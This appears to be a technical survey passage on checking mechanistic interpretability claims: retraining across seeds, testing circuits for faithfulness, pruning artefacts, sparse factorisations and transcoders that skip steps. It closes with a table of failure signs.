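A researcher who has found a mechanism in one network can check how typical it is by training the network again with different random seeds. The runs should use the same data and penalty, and the researcher should keep only those whose loss is within a tolerance chosen in advance. Otherwise, a difference in mechanism may only reflect a difference in performance.

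The number of runs limits what the comparison can detect. If 20% of runs produce a second mechanism, five runs will miss it 33% of the time, ten will miss it 11% of the time, and 20 will miss it about 1% of the time. Changing only the seed may also not be enough. Zhong and colleagues got different algorithms mainly by changing the width and the attention, so 20 runs that differ only in seed could all learn the same algorithm. Adding a few runs with other reasonable settings is useful.

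Before comparing the networks, the researcher has to remove differences that don't matter, by matching units and putting their weights on a common scale. Comparing what groups of units compute is often better than comparing single weights. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, for example, recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most strongly. In networks with the pizza's disc, the two numbers were usually equal or close together. By plotting these pairs for hundreds of networks, they could see which designs shared a representation without studying each network separately.

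Retraining a large language model 20 times is too expensive for most researchers. They can retrain a sparse autoencoder instead, but this tests only whether the description of one model is stable. A different model with the same loss might still use other features. Researchers who can't afford to train several autoencoders can estimate stability from one. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim and Dasari (2026) found that six statistics from a single TopK run predict well which features will recur. The best predictor was how crowded a feature's surroundings are. Features with many close neighbours were more likely to recur than isolated ones.

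Researchers should report the number of runs, the matching rule and how often each mechanism appeared. For instance, they might write that 17 of 20 networks placed the numbers on circles, that all 17 used between four and six frequencies, and that the other three remain unexplained. Readers can then treat circles as a common solution to the task, while knowing that the particular frequencies could vary and that a network nobody has examined could use a different mechanism.

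## Testing whether the simpler account is true of the model

Even if every training run learns the same mechanism, a researcher still has to identify it, and a search that rewards small explanations can return a wrong one. A typical search for a circuit switches off as much of the network as it can, by minimising

loss on the task + λ × number of nodes kept.

Neither term compares the circuit with the steps the network takes. The search only has to find nodes that give the right answers when the rest are turned off.

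Suppose a network has to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Let s be 1 if the first name is female and −1 if it is male, and let t encode the second name in the same way. The network adds three nodes, A = 2s, B = t and C = −t, and answers "her" if the total is positive. B and C cancel, so only the first name affects the answer. But if every example pairs a female name with a male one, t always equals −s, and C alone gives the right answer every time.

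| Nodes kept | Total | Names of opposite gender | Names of the same gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2s | Correct | Correct |
| A | 2s | Correct | Correct |
| C | −t | Correct | Wrong |

A search that accepts any accurate circuit could return A or C, but only A describes how the network chooses the pronoun.

### Sufficiency, necessity and unfamiliar inputs

A circuit is sufficient if the network still performs the task when everything else is off, and necessary if the network fails when only the circuit is off. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, measure both with the margin, which is how far the score for the right answer exceeds the score for wrong ones:

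sufficiency = margin with only the circuit on / margin of the full model

necessity = margin of the full model − margin with the circuit off.

On the opposite-gender examples, the full network's margin is 2. Node A has a sufficiency of 100% and a necessity of 2. Node C has a sufficiency of 50%, and its necessity is 1 because removing it leaves a total of 2s + t, which equals s. C therefore seems to account for half the margin, although B cancels everything it contributes.

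A correct account can also fail the necessity test. If a network contains two copies of the same circuit, either copy is sufficient, so the network still works when one is turned off.

Both scores depend on what replaces the missing activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method can greatly affect how faithful a circuit appears.

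A different kind of test uses unfamiliar inputs. In the example, two female names are enough to show that C is wrong. When the researcher doesn't know which inputs to try, a computer can search for those on which the circuit and the model differ most. Using this method, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found that two of the three published circuits it tested failed to behave like the full model.

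Comparisons between models also require each circuit to reproduce its own model equally well. A less accurate circuit can be smaller for that reason alone, so its small size doesn't show that the model is simpler.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments of Gao and colleagues and then tested the circuits in these ways. Drori trained four two-layer transformers on simple stories. One was dense, and the other three were sparse, with between one in 64 and one in 500 of their weights nonzero. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" after a name, to choose "him" or "her" in sentences like the one above, and to decide whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

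The replication mostly succeeded. At the same loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

Drori then changed the first task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the target word. The real task needed about 10 nodes, but 30 is still very few. There are about 2 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, so a search has many chances to find one that produces an arbitrary rule.

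Circuits for the real tasks could also differ from the model by leaving out an important step in its computation. In the full model, one attention head put most of its weight on the name when the model chose between "he" and "she". The pruned circuit contained none of the nodes that determine these weights, so the head weighted every word equally. The circuit still worked because the nodes the head copied from were strongly active on names and almost inactive on other words.

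Some nodes changed roles after pruning. One node was active on male names in the full model, but in the pruned model it responded to female names, with the opposite sign. Another seemed to detect questions in the pruned model, although in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question.

For the "him" or "her" task, Drori pruned one model 100 times with different random seeds, using only sentences with one male and one female name. 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on mixed-gender sentences and 81% on same-gender ones. Many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero on same-gender sentences because, like node C, they followed the rule "choose the opposite gender to the second name". With the same pruning settings, other seeds produced circuits that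 behaved quite differently.

Part of the problem may come from LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. Suppose the activations have a total size of 10 and contribute 2 towards the right answer. After rescaling to a total size of 1, that contribution becomes 0.2. If pruning reduces the total size to 1 and the contribution to 0.5, the rescaled contribution rises to 0.5. The pruned model is more confident, although it has lost three quarters of the evidence. When Drori fixed the scales at their values in the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes. Fixing the scales improved the answers for same-gender names in one model but made them worse in a smaller one, so rescaling can't explain all the failures.

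Drori says these results show a flaw in the pruning method and are little evidence of whether sparse training is worthwhile. Drori also set inactive nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The failures may therefore be less common in Gao and colleagues' circuits, at least one of which correctly predicted a mistake that the full model made on long lists.

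### Replies and a harder test

Gao welcomed the work and called the evidence that nodes behave differently after pruning "very crisp", but was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, because the original experiments had generally found the opposite. Gao also wondered what would happen in models trained without LayerNorm.

Another reply came from a researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler components. They had seen similar failures and blamed the practice of switching off everything outside the circuit at once. In a large network, a search can find parts to remove so that the effects of their absence cancel in exactly the way the task requires.

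The proposed remedy is to switch off random subsets of the other nodes, or to use a second search, called the adversary, to find the subset that raises the loss most. In the three-node example, if the researcher keeps C, the adversary can switch off A and leave B on. The total is then t − t = 0, so the circuit fails. If the researcher keeps A, the total is s, 2s or 3s on the training examples, whatever the adversary does with B and C, so A passes.

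An unrestricted adversary could also break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in particular inputs, so the researcher makes it choose one subset for a whole batch of examples. According to the reply, LayerNorm scales don't need to stay fixed under this test.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the idea to a language model with about 67 million parameters. It adds the adversary to an earlier version of the method, which used random ablations. In their announcement, the researchers report that the adversary seemed important for identifying which nodes affect the output. They think this casts some doubt on the circuits that most other methods find.

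### Pruning a finished image classifier

Sparse training takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if removing weights from an existing model had the same benefit. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested this on DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies photographs. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the model's weights, mostly with Wanda, a method that drops the weights with the smallest product of size and typical input. Zhang then trained the pruned models further to recover some of the lost accuracy, some on the correct labels and others to imitate the original model.

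Further training changes a model even without pruning. Zhang therefore gave a dense copy the same training on labels, so that any difference between it and the pruned models would reflect pruning.

For each of 100 classes, such as American alligator, Zhang looked for a small circuit that could predict whether the model would assign an image to that class. The circuits had to match the model's classifications, including its mistakes. When Zhang instead trained circuits on labels that put photographs of an unrelated class in the target class, they reached 92.9% accuracy on new images. This is an image version of Drori's nonsense task. But circuits trained on random labels stayed near 50%, so they couldn't learn a rule without some pattern in the images.

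To limit rescaling, Zhang made each LayerNorm in the circuit divide by

the larger of its scale in the full model and its scale in the circuit.

This LayerNorm clamp prevents the step from amplifying the remaining nodes. Using the full model's scale alone caused numerical overflows in training, and nine circuits ended up with no nodes.

Zhang measured fidelity with Cohen's kappa, which is

(agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

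If a model labels 10% of images "alligator", a circuit that always outputs "not an alligator" matches it on 90% of images but has a kappa of zero. For each class, Zhang found the lowest kappa among the circuits from the different models and trimmed the other circuits until their kappa fell to that level. The dense model's alligator circuit had a kappa of 0.72 and the lowest was 0.68, so trimming reduced the dense circuit from 16.7% to 15.8% of the nodes.

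The table shows average circuit sizes after matching. The modularity gap measures how much more cleanly the weights separate into groups than shuffled weights do.

| Model | Modularity gap | Circuit size, % of nodes | Difference from dense, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | 15.0 | – |
| 70% pruned, trained to imitate | 0.55 | 15.6 | +0.57 |
| 70% pruned, trained on labels | 0.54 | 15.8 | +0.75 |
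| 90% pruned, trained to imitate | 1.03 | 15.9 | +0.84 |
| 90% pruned, trained on labels | 1.03 | 15.8 | +0.72 |

Pruning made the weights more modular but the circuits slightly larger. In a separate comparison, the dense copy with further training had circuits 0.24 points larger than the original's, and the 70% pruned model trained on labels had circuits another 0.58 points larger. The pruned circuits contained about three and nine times fewer weights, but only because the models had fewer weights everywhere. The circuits' share of the surviving weights was at least as large as their share before pruning.

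The safeguards affected the result. In one comparison on 20 classes, the 90% pruned model's circuits were 0.29 points larger than the dense model's with the clamp and 2.32 points smaller without it, although neither difference was statistically clear. In one 90% pruned model, the circuits looked 6.1 points larger than the dense model's when the training images were shown with all the photographs of the target class first, and 1.46 points larger when the images were shuffled.

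Zhang also tested whether the dense circuits contained what the model needs to recognise each class. After removing 70% of the weights without further training, Zhang restored some of those inside a class's own circuit. This reversed 93% of the drop in the log-probability of the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or random sets of nodes reversed at most 42%. For alligators, removing the weights had lowered accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring some in the class's own circuit returned it to 92%.

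It is less certain that circuit size increased slightly than that it did not decrease. Pruned models are more fragile, so replacing nodes with their averages may harm them more and make their circuits look larger. When nodes were replaced with activations from other images instead, the difference was no longer clear for one of the 90% pruned models.

Zhang suggests that pruning removes weights from a computation that the model has already organised, whereas sparse training can organise the computation around the few available connections. This would explain why Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits and Zhang did not. But Gao and colleagues counted connections in language models, while Zhang counted nodes in image models. Drori also counted nodes and still found smaller circuits after sparse training, which supports Zhang's explanation. However, Drori's pruning method allowed the shortcuts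 that Zhang tried to prevent. A direct test would be to train Zhang's image model with sparse weights from the start and apply the same safeguards against shortcuts.

### Rewriting dense weights as sparse factors

A developer can also look for sparse structure in a finished model without deleting its weights one by one. In August 2026, Yan and colleagues proposed replacing each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix of ones has 10,000 nonzero weights, but a single unit that sums the 100 inputs and sends the total to all 100 outputs computes the same result with 200.

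The method chooses A and B to minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over typical activations h, with a fixed number of nonzero weights. It therefore preserves what the layer does on ordinary inputs, even if AB differs from W elsewhere. The researchers compared circuits only when the loss of the models containing the replacements differed by at most 0.001, unless they stated otherwise. When they replaced one matrix at a time, their circuits reached the same sufficiency and necessity with fewer connections than circuits from other methods. Exact factorisations of W into dense matrices needed more connections, so the advantage came from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix.

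Replacing all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small with sparse factorisations gave a loss of 3.90 because the errors accumulated, but adjusting the remaining nonzero values reduced it to 3.44. A sparse model trained with the same number of nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45, after training on 2.9 billion tokens, compared with 20.6 million for the factorisation and adjustment.

On two of four tasks, switching off the sparse-trained model's circuits barely reduced its performance or improved it, while the factorised model's circuits were necessary on all four. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on sufficiency, but it doesn't overturn the results of Gao and colleagues, because the sparse-trained model in this comparison had no limit on activations and kept about 32% of its weights, whereas their sparsest models kept about 0.1%.

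The circuits describe the factorised model, whose sparse weights only approximate GPT-2's. To use them to explain GPT-2 itself, a researcher should make the same intervention in both models and compare the effects. The tests also replaced all unselected units at once, so a circuit could still depend on effects that cancel each other out. This risk is smaller than in Drori's experiments because Yan and colleagues ranked units by their estimated effect on the task rather than training a mask to minimise the loss.

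### Replacements that skip a step

A sparse replacement can reproduce every layer's output and still misrepresent how one layer affects the next. A transcoder is a sparse layer trained to predict a neuron layer's output from that layer's input. Each feature in a per-layer transcoder contributes only to its own layer's output, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the output of every later layer, so a feature that persists through the model needs to appear only once.

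*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows how this saving can hide a step. The researchers built a small network by hand to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)". The first layer works out the two XORs, and the second combines them with AND.

They then trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. Each reproduced the network perfectly, but the cross-layer one used no features in the second layer. Its eight first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the input combinations that give a true answer, and the other four activated when one of the XORs was false. The real network can no longer compute the answer if the second-layer neuron or the connection between the layers is switched off, so the cross-layer transcoder leaves out a step that the network needs.

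The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it increases little when an active feature contributes to more layers. Some versions of the penalty depend on the combined length of a feature's output weights, but this length grows slowly as layers are added. By Pythagoras' theorem, one feature with output weights of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of 2, while four separate features would have a total length of 4.

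The same pattern appeared in language models. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The researchers also studied how Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. Per-layer transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs working alongside features specific to words for selling. With the cross-layer transcoder, the model appeared to have memorised the text.

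The verb features were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". This favours the per-layer account, but nobody knows the model's true mechanism, so some of the intermediate steps could be artefacts of the per-layer transcoders.

The researchers suggest penalising a feature's outputs to each layer separately, but they haven't tested this. A reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how many features were active in each layer. Drori suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than the 16 in training. The researchers agreed that this would be useful, but pointed out that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still use different steps. Agreement on new inputs is therefore enough for predicting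 behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the steps are right.

Per-layer transcoders can be wrong too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained them to imitate a network that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. They normally learned one feature for each number's positive values and one for its negative values. Olah then made one input, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the examples. The usual features need three activations to represent this input, while a dedicated feature needs one. The transcoder learned a dedicated feature, although the network processes this input the same way as any other.

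Olah almost removed the problem by also penalising differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the network, which measure how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. With the dedicated feature, changing one number affected the outputs for the other two, which doesn't happen in the network.

### Comparing two circuits

Researchers sometimes support an explanation by showing that two models share a circuit, but the similarity can come from how the circuits are compared. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs, then compared circuits from a dense model with circuits from a model that had 75% of its weights at zero. The circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. They seemed to share many of the ten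 highest-scoring attention heads, but this overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equal scores at random.

For example, in the extreme case where all 128 heads have the same score and the program always takes the first ten, two unrelated models will share all ten. If it instead picks ten at random for each model, they will share fewer than one on average.

Sheng and Fu recommend reporting which circuit the comparison uses, how the researcher extracted it and how the comparison works. Different searches of the same model can also return different nodes. In Zhang's experiments, the circuits from two searches were similar in size, but only about 65% of the nodes that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. A researcher can therefore be more confident about the size of such a circuit than about exactly which nodes it contains.

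### Signs that an explanation is wrong

The nonsense task is a good first check because it tests the search method before anyone spends time interpreting a particular circuit. The researcher can then test the circuit on unfamiliar inputs and switch off different subsets of the nodes outside it. The remaining checks depend on whether the claim is about one model, a comparison between models or a sparse replacement.

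| Possible failure | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The search can produce rules that the model doesn't follow | It finds a small circuit for a nonsense task, or a circuit that is more accurate than the model |
| The circuit uses a coincidence in the examples | The circuit and the model give different answers on inputs without the coincidence |
| Nodes change roles when the others are off | Their activations follow a different pattern in the full model |
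| Effects of the removed nodes cancel | The circuit fails when some of those nodes are on again |
| LayerNorm amplifies weak evidence | Performance falls when the researcher limits the rescaling |
| The model doesn't need the circuit, or has a backup | Switching off the circuit barely changes the model's performance |
| The result depends on chance in the search | Different seeds give circuits that behave differently on new inputs |
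| Further training caused a change credited to pruning | A dense model with the same further training changes as much |
| A circuit is smaller because it imitates its model less closely | The difference disappears at matched fidelity |
| A circuit has fewer weights only because the whole model does | Its share of the surviving weights and its number of nodes haven't fallen |
| A replacement describes itself but not the original model | The same intervention has different effects in the two models |
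| A transcoder skips an intermediate step | It has few active features in a layer whose removal breaks the model |
| A transcoder memorises a repeated example | A feature responds to that whole example, and the Jacobians differ there |
| Two circuits appear to match because of how the program breaks ties | The overlap falls when it breaks ties at random |
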